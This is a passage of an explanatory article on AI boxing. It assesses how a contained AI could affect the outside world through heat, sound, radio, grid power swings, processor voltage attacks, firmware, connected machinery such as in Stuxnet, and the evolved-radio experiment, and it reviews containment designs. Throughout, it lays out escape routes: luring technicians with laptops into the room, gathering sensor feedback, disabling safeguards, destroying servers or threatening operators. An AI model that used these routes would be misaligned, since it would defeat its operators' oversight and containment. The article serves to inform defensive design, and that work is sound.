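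Security monitoring could create the missing listener. Staat and colleagues recommend watching the radio spectrum for unusual signals, and an organisation might well give that job to an AI. If the organisation used another copy of the boxed model, that copy would have a good receiver close to the box and instructions to look for hidden messages. It would also have much of the knowledge needed to read them, and it would decide what to report to the operators.

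## What can a computer do to the world outside when nothing is listening?

An emission can change something even if nobody decodes it. A critic made this point in an online discussion of a 2019 design for an AI in a sealed, shielded room. One of the designers had argued that if the AI discovered an unknown kind of signal, nobody outside could detect it, because nobody would know it existed. The critic replied that the signal might still move matter or feed into some other channel, and added that the room would need a power supply and perhaps cooling.

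The designer answered that a computer can only move matter inside itself. That movement could produce sound and light, but the shielding would block them, and a cap on the computer's power would limit the amount. The designer conceded that the argument about undetectable signals had been hasty, but still thought a lone person or computer was unlikely to produce an unknown kind of signal. The critic objected that nobody can prove something physically impossible, only impossible under a particular model of physics. The designer agreed and suggested estimating a probability instead, and the discussion moved on to whether the AI would want to leave.

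The critic's point holds without any unknown physics, because the heat from an ordinary computer already changes the room around it. The designer's claim about matter is wrong if taken literally, since a computer's fan blows air out of the case. The power cap is a better argument, because a computer that draws 300 watts can't, on average, put out more than 300 watts of heat, sound, light and radio combined.

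However, the cap doesn't limit the energy that other machines use in response, such as an air conditioner that starts when its thermostat gets a degree warmer. To find out what an emission could do, someone has to examine both the computer and what is nearby.

### What an ordinary computer puts out

The table gives rough figures for a desktop computer with a monitor and loudspeakers. They vary a lot between machines.

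| Output | Typical size | What it could change unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 50–500 watts | The temperature of a small room, by a few degrees; a thermostat |
| Moving air | 1–2 cubic metres per minute from one fan | Dust or loose paper near the outlet |
| Sound | 0.1 microwatts from the fans; 1 milliwatt from loudspeakers | A person's attention or sleep; in rare cases, a mechanical part |
| Light | 100–150 lumens from the monitor | A light sensor within a metre or two |
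| Stray radio | About 10 nanowatts at any one frequency | Reception on a nearby radio |
| Changing power draw | Up to a few hundred watts | The voltage on the same circuit, by about 0.2% |

Heat is by far a computer's largest output, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. A computer running at 100 watts warms a room about as much as a person sitting in it does. If a small office loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than its surroundings, a computer running at 500 watts would eventually make it 5 degrees warmer. That could make an air conditioner turn on or lead somebody to prop the door open, but it wouldn't start a fire.

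Sound carries much less energy. A loudspeaker playing at 80 decibels, measured a metre away, changes the air pressure there by about one part in 500,000. Sound at that level can annoy people, but it barely moves most objects.

An object can respond much more strongly to a sound that matches its resonant frequency, the rate at which it naturally vibrates. In 2022, the Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen retold a colleague's story about laptops from the Windows XP era. A manufacturer had found that playing the music video for Janet Jackson's "Rhythm Nation" crashed some of its laptops, as well as a nearby laptop that wasn't playing it. The song contained one of the resonant frequencies of the laptops' hard disks, and the manufacturer solved the problem by filtering it out of the audio.

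This is only an anecdote, but it is a good example of direct influence, because one computer changed what another was doing even though the second had no microphone program, no agreed code and no infection. The effect was very crude, since the sound could only stop the disk from working. Solid-state drives, which most new laptops use, have no moving parts for sound to disturb.

A monitor's light is also weak. A bright white screen gives about 40 lux at 1 metre, roughly a tenth of normal office lighting. In a dark room, that might be enough to turn off a lamp that switches itself on at dusk. An AI could then turn the lamp on and off by darkening and brightening the screen, although it would need to know that the lamp was there.

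### Could stray radio upset other equipment?

Radio interference might seem more likely to affect equipment in the next room. In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits a home computer's stray field to 200 microvolts per metre at a distance of 3 metres, for frequencies from 216 to 960 MHz. At other frequencies, the limit is between 100 and 500 microvolts per metre.

The standard IEC 61000-4-3 describes how to test whether equipment keeps working in a radio field. Manufacturers commonly test office and household equipment at 3 volts per metre and industrial equipment at 10. The lower level is 15,000 times the FCC's limit of 200 microvolts per metre. Power rises with the square of the field, so the computer would have to radiate 225 million times as much power to reach that test level, or about 2.7 watts instead of 12 nanowatts.

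Offices contain much stronger radio sources than a computer. A mobile phone transmitting at 200 milliwatts produces about 2.5 volts per metre at 1 metre away. Equipment that keeps working beside a phone is unlikely to fail because of a computer across the room.

The factor of 15,000 is only a rough guide, partly because the FCC allows stronger emissions from equipment sold for business use, which includes most servers. The limit for this equipment in the same frequency range is 210 microvolts per metre at 10 metres, equivalent to about 700 at 3 metres. That reduces the factor to about 4,300.

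Test laboratories measure a computer's emissions while it runs normal software, and hostile software might produce stronger ones. The LoRa experiments by Sun and colleagues showed that software can shape what a video cable emits. But even if software raised the field to 100 times the home limit, the field would still be 150 times weaker than the 3-volt test level.

The limit also applies separately to each narrow band of frequencies, typically 120 kHz wide, so a computer could reach it in many bands at once. Reaching it in all 6,200 such bands between 216 and 960 MHz would give a combined field of about 16 millivolts per metre, which is still about 190 times too weak.

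Distance matters more, because the field is much stronger close to a cable. The rule that the field halves when the distance doubles does not hold within a few tens of centimetres of the cable, so a measurement taken at 3 metres cannot rule out interference with a device resting on it. Old or damaged equipment may also fail in a weaker field than its manufacturer used to test new units. A hospital or laboratory with a delicate instrument beside the box should therefore test the two together.

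Radio receivers are the main exception, because they have to respond to very weak signals. The FCC limits radio emissions from computers largely to protect them. A GPS signal at the ground has a field of roughly 4 microvolts per metre, while the FCC allows a home computer to emit up to 500 microvolts per metre at that frequency, measured 3 metres away. A GPS receiver uses the known GPS waveform to help it reject other signals, but a computer that concentrated its emissions on the GPS frequency might still stop a receiver a few metres away from working. Noise from USB 3 cables, a more familiar example, can make a nearby wireless mouse respond slowly or stop.

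So a boxed AI might be able to block weak radio signals near the computer without anyone having to decode anything. The effect depends on how the blocked device is designed to handle a lost signal. For example, a wireless alarm system might report a fault, and a guard might come to check it.

### Power swings from large training runs

A single desktop barely affects the electricity supply, but a data centre that trains large AI models can affect a regional grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Its authors are from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, so they had access to measurements from real training runs.

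During training, tens of thousands of processors, called GPUs, each work on part of the data at close to full power. They then stop to combine their results, and their power use falls almost to its idle level. Each GPU must wait for all the others before continuing, so their power use rises and falls together. This cycle repeats anywhere from about once per second to once every few tens of seconds. In the largest runs, the total power can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts.

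*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the power swing for Nvidia's H100, a GPU that uses 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. The power supply equipment is 90% efficient, so a 600-watt change at the GPU becomes 667 watts at the grid, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs.

Only part of that swing can drive a resonance, because a resonance responds mainly to a smooth wave at one frequency, and the power demand switches abruptly between high and low. If the GPUs compute for 80% of each cycle, the main smooth wave within the demand rises 24.9 megawatts above the average and falls the same amount below it.

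Grid engineers worry about these rhythms because a power system has its own resonant frequencies. Below about 1 hertz (one cycle per second), generators in distant regions can swing against each other through long transmission lines. According to Choukse and colleagues, generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants can swing against each other at about 1 to 2.5 hertz. From about 7 hertz upwards, the long shafts that connect turbines to their generators can twist back and forth. A load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up an oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. Prolonged twisting can weaken or break a shaft.

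Most of the energy in the measured power swings was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, a range that overlaps with the frequencies of oscillations between generators but not with those at which shafts twist. But *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 hertz, within the high-power part of the training cycle, and these could reach the shafts' frequencies.

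In January 2019, a malfunctioning generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation in the grid with a power swing of about 200 megawatts. The oscillation continued until the unit was out of service, but didn't cause serious disruption. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronised part of a large training load could be much bigger than 200 megawatts.

AI data centres are growing towards that size. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts and reports that some 2-gigawatt sites are already partly running. It also quotes a director at Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, who compared the load from AI data centres to that of steel mills, with "very fast, very large ramps". According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations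 near 1 hertz.

An oscillation can be strong enough for monitoring equipment to detect but far too weak to cause a blackout or break a turbine. Choukse and colleagues cite a 2019 study by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, which found that most of the main large-scale oscillations die away quickly. Utilities can also restrict how fast a customer's load changes and how much it varies at the critical frequencies.

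Data centre operators have ways to comply. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that gives the GPUs extra work whenever their power use drops, which keeps the total steadier. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software completely removed the training pulses on a large cluster. An AI with control of the cluster might be able to switch such software off. Choukse and colleagues also examined energy storage in the equipment racks, which would be harder for the AI to bypass if it couldn't send commands to the storage.

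These power swings are the largest known physical effect of AI computing on the outside world that needs no decoder. But they are a side effect of how engineers organise training, and the model being trained doesn't set their timing. A boxed AI that only answers questions also draws much less power. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* treats answering requests as small-scale, intermittent work with a limited effect on the grid. A single server with eight H100s could swing by about 5.3 kilowatts, as much as two electric kettles use and 1/12,500 of the swing from the cluster of 100,000.

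Even an AI that controlled a whole cluster could use this route only to raise and lower demand for electricity. That might disturb the grid, but the AI couldn't direct power to a particular building or unlock a particular door.

### Why steering is harder than causing

A computer can have some effect on the outside world just by emitting enough energy or setting off something ready to respond. Steering events is harder, because the computer has to bring about one particular outcome, and the right action usually depends on what is happening at the time.

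In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller can achieve with a given amount of information. They measure success by how far the controller reduces the entropy of the system, meaning the uncertainty about which state it is in. A thermostat, for example, takes a room that could be at many temperatures and keeps it close to one. Their result is:

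ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller. ΔH_open is the largest reduction in the system's entropy that the controller can achieve without observing the system. ΔH_closed is the reduction it can achieve when it observes the system and adjusts its actions. I(X;C) is the mutual information between X and C, which measures the information the controller gains by observing. Each bit it gains can therefore reduce the system's entropy by at most one extra bit.

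Their simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or reverse it, like a lamp with a single push button. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, somebody who presses the button without seeing the lamp will leave it equally likely to be on or off, so the open-loop reduction in uncertainty is zero. If they can see the lamp, they gain one bit of information and can make sure it ends up off, which removes the one bit of uncertainty.

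If the lamp instead had a separate "off" button, anybody could press it without looking and the lamp would end up off. Touchette and Lloyd call actions like this dissipative because they bring several starting states to the same final state. These actions need no information about the system. Damage often has the same property. A smashed lamp is dark whether it was on or off before, so a controller that can't see is generally better at breaking things than at operating them.

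Reducing uncertainty is also necessary for control, but not sufficient. An "off" button makes the lamp's state certain, but it doesn't help somebody who wants the lamp on.

Touchette and Lloyd also proved that, in open-loop control, choosing actions at random can't beat always taking the best single action. An AI that can't see the results of its actions therefore can't make up for the missing feedback by acting unpredictably.

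The need for information is greatest in chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly. One example in their paper is the logistic map, a formula that gives each new value of a quantity from the last:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

When r is 4, a small uncertainty in x doubles at each step on average. Somebody who knows x to within one part in a thousand loses nearly all of that knowledge after ten steps. To steer the system, a controller that can only make small adjustments to r, within the range where the system stays chaotic, has to take in information at least as fast as the uncertainty grows. Without observations, its adjustments only disturb the system.

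The weather is chaotic too, so the warm air from a computer's fan probably does change which storms form several weeks later. In that sense the critic in the online discussion was more than right, since the computer might eventually move a very large amount of matter. But the AI can't control this effect, because it can't measure the atmosphere well enough to tell whether running its fan faster would cause a storm in a given place or prevent one.

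A bigger energy supply wouldn't solve this problem, because the AI usually lacks knowledge of the system or a useful way to affect it. Under the second law of thermodynamics, when open-loop control reduces uncertainty in one place, entropy has to rise by at least as much somewhere else. At room temperature, this takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which any computer can supply.

### Acting from a box with little or no view

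If a boxed AI receives nothing from outside, I(X;C) is zero, and the AI can do no better than the best open-loop action. That action may still be useful, because the AI can choose it using what it learned in training. It might know, for example, that offices empty in the evening and that most thermostats respond to a change of about a degree.

The AI might also know how people usually react to a faulty machine. If a computer makes a loud noise for long enough, somebody will probably come to look at it, whatever they were doing before. Like the "off" button, this leads to the same result from many starting situations. Nobody has to decode the noise or realise that it was deliberate.

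Provoking predictable human reactions is probably the most useful direct influence a lone AI has. A technician who comes to fix a noisy computer may bring a laptop into the room, which would put a possible receiver within range. But the AI can't choose who comes or what they do, and the easiest way to stop the noise is to switch the computer off. Any ban on laptops near the computer should therefore cover repairs too.

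Few air-gapped computers block all information from outside. The AI can learn something about its users from the questions they type. If it can run its own programs, it may also be able to read the computer's clock, temperature sensors and fan speeds, and could use them to check whether an action had worked. For example, if it ran the processor hard to warm the room and the temperature at the air inlet then fell, it could infer that an air conditioner had started. By repeating this, it could learn how much heat would start the air conditioner and then control when it ran.

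The bound limits how much a sensor like this can help. If the sensor reports whole degrees and only eight values occur, each reading provides at most 3 bits. In practice it would provide much less, because the temperature changes slowly and each reading is similar to the last. Nearly all of the information would also be about the temperature of one room, so it wouldn't help in steering anything that doesn't affect that temperature.

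The theory doesn't fully cover an AI that learns as it goes. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers that use memory, learning and adaptation for future work. An AI could combine thousands of weak readings over several months, so a limit of 3 bits per reading shouldn't reassure operators who let it collect readings indefinitely. The AI needs readings to combine, though, and operators can keep many of them from it by blocking its programs' access to the sensors.

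Access to sensors matters most where the computer's outputs are large. The power meters in a data centre may record the grid's voltage and frequency, which would show an AI controlling a large cluster how the grid responded when it changed the cluster's load. Operators have good reason to keep the AI from reading those measurements.

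## What hardware can a boxed AI operate or damage?

A boxed AI needs no outside listener to operate a device, but the device must already be connected to the computer. The connection may be a cable to other equipment or a track on the computer's own circuit board, and a program must send commands over it.

### Parts inside the computer

On many computers, software can set fan speeds, stop and start a hard disk, and switch indicator lights on and off. Researchers have used all of these parts as transmitters, but they are weak actuators because they move almost nothing outside the case.

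Software can wear some parts out. The warranty on a one-terabyte consumer solid-state drive often covers about 600 terabytes of writing. A program that wrote one gigabyte per second would reach that total in about a week, although many drives keep working well past that total. Stopping the fans usually does less harm, because modern processors slow down and then shut off when they get too hot.

Voltage settings can do more damage, and *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that software can use them to permanently destroy the processor of the server it runs on. Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely even when the main processor has crashed. On the Supermicro board in the experiment, this controller was connected to the chip that sets the processor's voltage. The researchers'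 software used that connection to raise the voltage to about 2.84 volts, above the processor's specified maximum of 1.52. The processor failed within seconds, and the server never started again. The researchers destroyed a second, identical processor and then stopped, partly because of the cost.

The software needed root privileges, which give full control of the operating system, and a board with this weakness. It did not need physical access or the management controller's password. The researchers also crashed two other Supermicro boards of the same generation by lowering the voltage, but those machines were borrowed and they did not try to destroy them. A board from the next generation checks that firmware updates are genuine and blocks the relevant commands, and the researchers believe it is not vulnerable. So an AI with root privileges could destroy some servers, but the one it runs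 on may not be vulnerable.

Lowering the voltage by the right amount made the processor miscalculate without crashing. Chen and Oswald used these errors to attack SGX, an Intel feature that protects data even from the computer's own administrator. In 253 attempts over about nine hours, they recovered a secret key 66 times. This may be more useful to a boxed AI than breaking the processor, because it could reveal data that the operators thought was safe inside the box, although the AI would still have nobody outside to send the key to.

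### What an AI would gain by damaging its own computer

Destroying the processor would also stop any AI running on it. The operators could lose a server, and perhaps work they had not backed up, but the AI would be no closer to a network. Chen and Oswald suggest that criminals could threaten to destroy a processor unless the owner paid a ransom. A boxed AI could make the same threat through its permitted output, but the operators could respond by cutting the power. They would risk losing the processor, but the AI would stop running whether or not it carried out the threat.

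A breakdown would probably bring a technician, whose laptop might serve as a receiver, but a dead server can't send anything to it. A temporary fault would be more useful to the AI. On an ASRock server board, the researchers switched off the processor's power supply. Restarting the machine remotely only left it in an endless loop, so somebody had to go to the server and disconnect the power. If the operators restarted an AI that had caused such a fault, it might be running again while the technician was still in the room.

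If operators return a failed server to its manufacturer with the storage drives still inside, any files the AI saved on them leave the building. As with a USB drive that somebody carries out, the files do nothing until someone opens or runs them. Operators can stop the files from leaving by keeping or destroying the drives.

### Equipment connected to the computer

The consequences can be much larger when the computer is connected to machinery. A laboratory computer may control heaters, pumps and robotic arms. In a factory, the computer usually sends instructions to an industrial controller, a small dedicated computer that runs the valves and motors. Control-room screens normally only show what is happening and pass on operators' instructions.

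Connected equipment often reports its own state, such as a temperature or a motor speed, and the same cable can carry both these reports and the AI's commands. An AI that can read the reports can choose its next command according to what the last one did, instead of acting open-loop. In the terms of Touchette and Lloyd's bound, I(X;C) is then above zero.

A device's design limits what an AI can do with it. A heater can only heat, and a good one contains a thermal fuse that cuts the current at a set temperature regardless of the software. A robot is harder to assess, because its designers did not decide in advance everything it would touch. An arm with a loose cable and a network socket within reach might be able to plug in the cable and end the air gap, though it would need a camera or another sensor to do this reliably. Operators can prevent this by checking what the arm can reach as well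 as what it is supposed to do.

### Stuxnet

The best-known attack on equipment behind an air gap is Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant separated uranium isotopes in fast-spinning gas centrifuges, arranged in groups called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an earlier version of the malware that closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges and a later one that changed the speed of their motors. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) reports that the earlier version was apparently active by late 2007 and targeted six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant.

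Stuxnet moved these valves and motors without any added hardware, by changing the programs on industrial controllers that the plant's builders had already connected to them. It mostly relied on legitimate features of the control equipment. Langner argues that the worst vulnerabilities in industrial control systems are features of this kind rather than bugs.

The plant had a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and released excess pressure. But that system ran on programmable controllers too, and the earlier version of Stuxnet attacked it. The server in the PMFault experiment had a similar weakness, because software could turn off the voltage chip's protection against excessive current. A safety limit that the AI's software can change is much weaker than one built into the hardware, such as a thermal fuse.

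The damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspection reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. Up to 10% of these centrifuges failed each year, so the plant might have lost around 870 in a year even without an attack. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet looked for. However, a motor frequency in the malware's code closely matched the one that officials gave for the Iranian centrifuge, and Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

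Analysts disagree about why the damage was not greater. A later report from the same institute, quoted in the Iran Times, concluded that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack may be harder than people think. Langner argues that the attackers deliberately held back so that the failures would look like ordinary breakdowns. The code is good evidence for this. The earlier version monitored the centrifuges closely and apparently stopped before causing a catastrophe, and the later version left the protection system alone, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. The number of broken centrifuges is therefore a poor guide to how much damage software could have done there.

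### Which steps depended on people

The Natanz control systems had no Internet connection, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet in. Albright and colleagues thought that the plant's own staff might have done so unknowingly, on a removable drive. Langner believes that the attackers infected the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, who then brought them to the plant. According to Aksunger (2024), in *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in January 2024 that Erik van Sabben, an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence, installed equipment containing the malware in 2007. The NL Times adds that the equipment was probably a water pump, and that it is unclear whether he knew about his part in the sabotage. Different versions of Stuxnet may well have arrived by different routes.

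People also did a lot of work before the malware arrived. In *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) reconstructed a possible attack for the security company Symantec, which they called speculation based on the malware's technical features. The attackers would have needed the plant's design documents, a copy of its control equipment for testing, and five to ten core developers for about six months. The attackers also used digital certificates from two companies to make their software look legitimate, and someone may have entered the companies' premises to steal them.

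Once inside, the malware spread automatically between computers in search of one that engineers used to program the controllers. Such computers often had no network connection, so somebody might again have to carry the malware across on a removable drive. Because the attackers could not count on reaching that computer from outside, they built everything needed for the sabotage into the malware.

The table compares these steps with the position of an AI that starts on a computer inside a similar plant.

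| Step | In the Stuxnet attack | For an AI that starts inside |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the plant works | People obtained design documents and expert knowledge | Some of it may be in the computer's files |
| Write the code | People wrote it | The AI could write it |
| Test the code | People probably built a working copy of the equipment | The AI could test it only on the real plant |
| Get past the air gap | People carried in a device, knowingly or not | Unnecessary |
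| Reach a computer that programs the controllers | Automatic, with help from people who moved drives | Unnecessary if it starts on that computer |
| Change the controllers' programs | Automatic | Possible if its programs have the same access |
| Move the valves and motors | Automatic, through the plant's existing wiring | The same |

An air gap is meant to keep attackers out, but an AI that starts inside does not need to break in. Langner criticised plant owners who responded to Stuxnet by relying more heavily on air gaps, because he thought this showed they misunderstood the attack. An air gap would give even less protection against an AI that the owners had put on the control computer themselves.

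Missing knowledge about the plant could still be a serious obstacle. Langner argues that nobody could have learned enough about Natanz from its network traffic and computer settings alone. He also thinks the attackers must have tested the code on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently. An AI without a test site would have to experiment on the plant itself, and a failed experiment might break something too early or alert the engineers.

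However, an AI could adapt in ways that Stuxnet could not. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, which would have made the earlier version of the malware useless. An AI that could read the new settings could change its plan. It could also make small adjustments and learn from the sensor readings. Nobody knows how far this could replace inside knowledge and a test site, and it would probably vary a great deal between a simple pumping station and a uranium plant.

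Neither would need contact with anyone outside during the attack. In August 2010, Iran blocked connections to the servers that the attackers had used to monitor and update Stuxnet, but the malware kept running on its own, as its makers had intended. By then the attackers couldn't have called it off, and Langner says they had never had a way to remove the malicious code from infected controllers.

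Stuxnet's control of the centrifuges also did not help it leave the plant. It spread through laptops, USB sticks and shared networks, and eventually infected about 100,000 computers around the world. Langner points out that it could not have escaped when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, as a popular story claims, because the controllers held only the sabotage code and not the part that infected other computers. An AI could likewise have complete control of a plant's machinery and still need an ordinary computer or drive to get a copy of itself out.

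### The evolved radio

An inventory of a computer's parts and connections may miss something that an AI could find. An experiment in 2002 unexpectedly produced a radio receiver, but nothing in it transmitted a message. It therefore doesn't show that software can invent a radio and use it to get past an air gap, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of this.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The circuits used ten transistors, which a computer could connect in different ways by setting switches on the board. An evolutionary algorithm generated many arrangements, tested each one on the real board and combined the best to make new ones. The target was a steady 25 kHz signal, produced without the capacitors engineers normally use to set an oscillator's timing.

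Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so no early circuit would have scored on frequency. The algorithm therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if the output was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough to pass for oscillation during each two-millisecond measurement. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the programmable switches, which the experimenters had provided only to connect the transistors, formed part of the receiver.

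Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type could change an oscillator's frequency by up to 30%.

Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of search can exploit any physical property that affects a circuit's behaviour, including those the designers ignored. They were mainly interested in how new senses evolve. They argued that the radio was only the second device to construct its own sensor in a way that resembled natural evolution, after an electrochemical "ear" Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They also thought that a simulation could not produce such a sensor in practice, because its programmers must specify in advance which parts of the environment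 can affect the circuit.

The result is a reason to doubt that operators of a boxed AI can list every sensor in the machine. But the evolved circuits only received signals, and the computers they picked up were not trying to send them anything. The circuits also did not decode any data, and their scores depended only on the strength, frequency and steadiness of their output.

The search also relied on a score after every trial. An AI looking for a new way to sense its surroundings could score its own trials, because the results would appear inside the box. If it were looking for a new way to transmit, the results would appear at a receiver outside, and it would not know which attempts had worked. A similar search is therefore much better suited to finding an unexpected sensor than an unexpected transmitter.

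The algorithm could also rearrange the circuit, which software on an ordinary computer can't do. Some computers, however, contain field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose internal connections software can change. In an earlier experiment that Bird and Layzell describe, evolution on such a chip produced a circuit that could distinguish two tones without the usual timing components. An AI that could freely reconfigure such a chip would be closer to the conditions of the experiment than one that could only run programs on a fixed processor.

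### The access an AI would need

An AI that can only print answers has no direct control over the computer's parts, but it can still act on equipment if somebody has connected its answers to a device. For example, if a laboratory uses a script that turns the AI's text into instructions for a robot, the AI is operating the robot, even if its developers think of it as a system that only writes text.

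Wrong figures on a screen can also lead to damaged equipment if people act on them. *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) describes malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation software. According to an account quoted in *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026), the consequences could range from faulty research to catastrophic damage to real equipment. The malware had to run on the victims' computers, but a boxed AI whose job was to do the calculations could give wrong results directly. It would still depend on engineers to trust its figures and build from them.

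An AI that can run its own programs can do more, depending on its account's privileges. An ordinary account can usually keep the processor busy and fill a disk, and can command a connected instrument if the operating system allows it. Chen and Oswald's attack needed root privileges on the physical server. Operators often run untrusted programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, where root privileges do not normally give access to the real machine's voltage controls.

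Firmware, the software built into individual components, gives the deepest control. It runs on disks, network cards and management controllers, largely hidden from the operating system. On the vulnerable board, anyone with root privileges could replace the management controller's firmware, because the board did not properly check who was installing it or whether it was genuine. That firmware is stored on its own memory chip, so erasing the server's disks and reinstalling the operating system would not remove a malicious version.

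The management controller can also have its own network connection. The board that Chen and Oswald studied had one network port just for the controller and another that the controller could share with the main processor. If operators disconnect a server from the office network but leave a cable in its management port, the server is not air-gapped.

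## Should a safety argument rely on nobody listening?

A safety argument is a reasoned case that a system will not cause serious harm under stated conditions. The operators of a boxed AI might argue that its emissions are harmless because nobody outside has a working receiver. Given how much a receiver needs, often nobody will have one, but the argument depends on what surrounds the box, which the operators may not control.

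### Warnings about physical isolation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered confining an AI in a physical container. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies says that even without a robotic arm, the AI could still generate radio waves by moving electrons in its processors and use them to manipulate devices. The suggested remedy is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

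In this scenario, the radio waves act on a device directly, so nobody has to be listening. But the scenario doesn't specify which device would respond or whether the response would help the AI. A computer's stray radio field is thousands of times weaker than the fields that office equipment withstands in standard tests, so it could probably do little more than block weak radio signals nearby.

*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three ways an AI might get messages out of an inadequate box: hacking, radio waves, and a cooling fan that changes speed in Morse code. Some versions of the fan example add a human sympathiser who reads the code, but a lone AI doesn't have such an accomplice.

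The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed running a boxed AI in a virtual machine, which would limit its access to the real hardware and make it harder for the AI to control a fan or a video cable. The AI could still cause some emissions, because programs in a virtual machine run on the real processor and affect its power use.

The reference entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes a game for which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is known. One player pretends to be a boxed AI and tries to persuade another, the guard, to let it out. They communicate only by text. Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin have both won many of their games as the AI, but not all. These results are a good reason to worry about an AI's permitted output, but they are not evidence about radio or sound, because the guard has agreed to read whatever the AI writes.

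Some critics reject boxing altogether because people cannot foresee every channel that a much more capable AI might find. In the online discussion of the sealed room, one commenter argued that an AI is not safe at all unless it would be safe with unlimited power. That may be a sensible standard for deciding whether to build an AI, but it doesn't help operators who already have one choose between a weak box and a strong one.

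*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more optimistic that defenders can foresee channels. It argues that the number of independent physical channels is finite and that a defender can cover them all by reducing the capacity of each. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong claim and invites readers to challenge it.

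Unforeseen receivers may be a bigger gap in a safety argument than unforeseen channels. Physicists know a lot about how signals travel, but nobody has an inventory of everything in a building that might respond to a signal. Operators who searched only for radios would have missed all fourteen devices that Staat and colleagues tested.

### A room designed to keep information in

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a human operator locked in a sealed room with an AI called BoMAI. BoMAI shows the operator text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The idea draws on "oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom studied in 2012.

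The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. The computer is built into the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the room and kill the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than a coal miner's, and think a large company could afford the room.

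They assume that information can cross space in only four ways: matter waves such as sound, pieces of matter, light (including radio), and gravitational waves. They also assume that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes, and cannot control any particles from their body that pass through glass. They conclude that engineers could limit the number of bits the operator sends out of the room during a session to whatever number is required.

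The glass box needs a solid support, and vibrations can travel through that support. Cohen and colleagues would first weaken the vibrations, for example by detecting them and producing opposite ones, then add random noise in the next part of the support to hide the rest. Shannon's formula then gives a value for X. If the noise were a million times stronger than the remaining signal across a 10 kHz band, the capacity would be about 0.014 bits per second, or 52 bits in an hour. Doubling the length of the session would double X, so the design also needs a time limit.

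The table shows what the design relies on for each route, and whether it would still work if somebody outside had a detector.

| Route out of the room | What blocks it | Would it work against a prepared listener? |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration and heat through the support | Damping and added noise | Yes, up to X bits |
| Light and radio | Concrete and the Faraday cage | Yes, at the frequencies the cage blocks |
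| Matter that breaks the glass | Pressure sensors and explosives | Yes |
| Neutrinos | A person blocks only about one every few years | Yes |
| Muons | A lead lining, or nobody having a detector | Only if the lead is thick enough |
| Gravitational waves | The signal is too weak, and a session is too short to set up a detector | Yes, with known materials |

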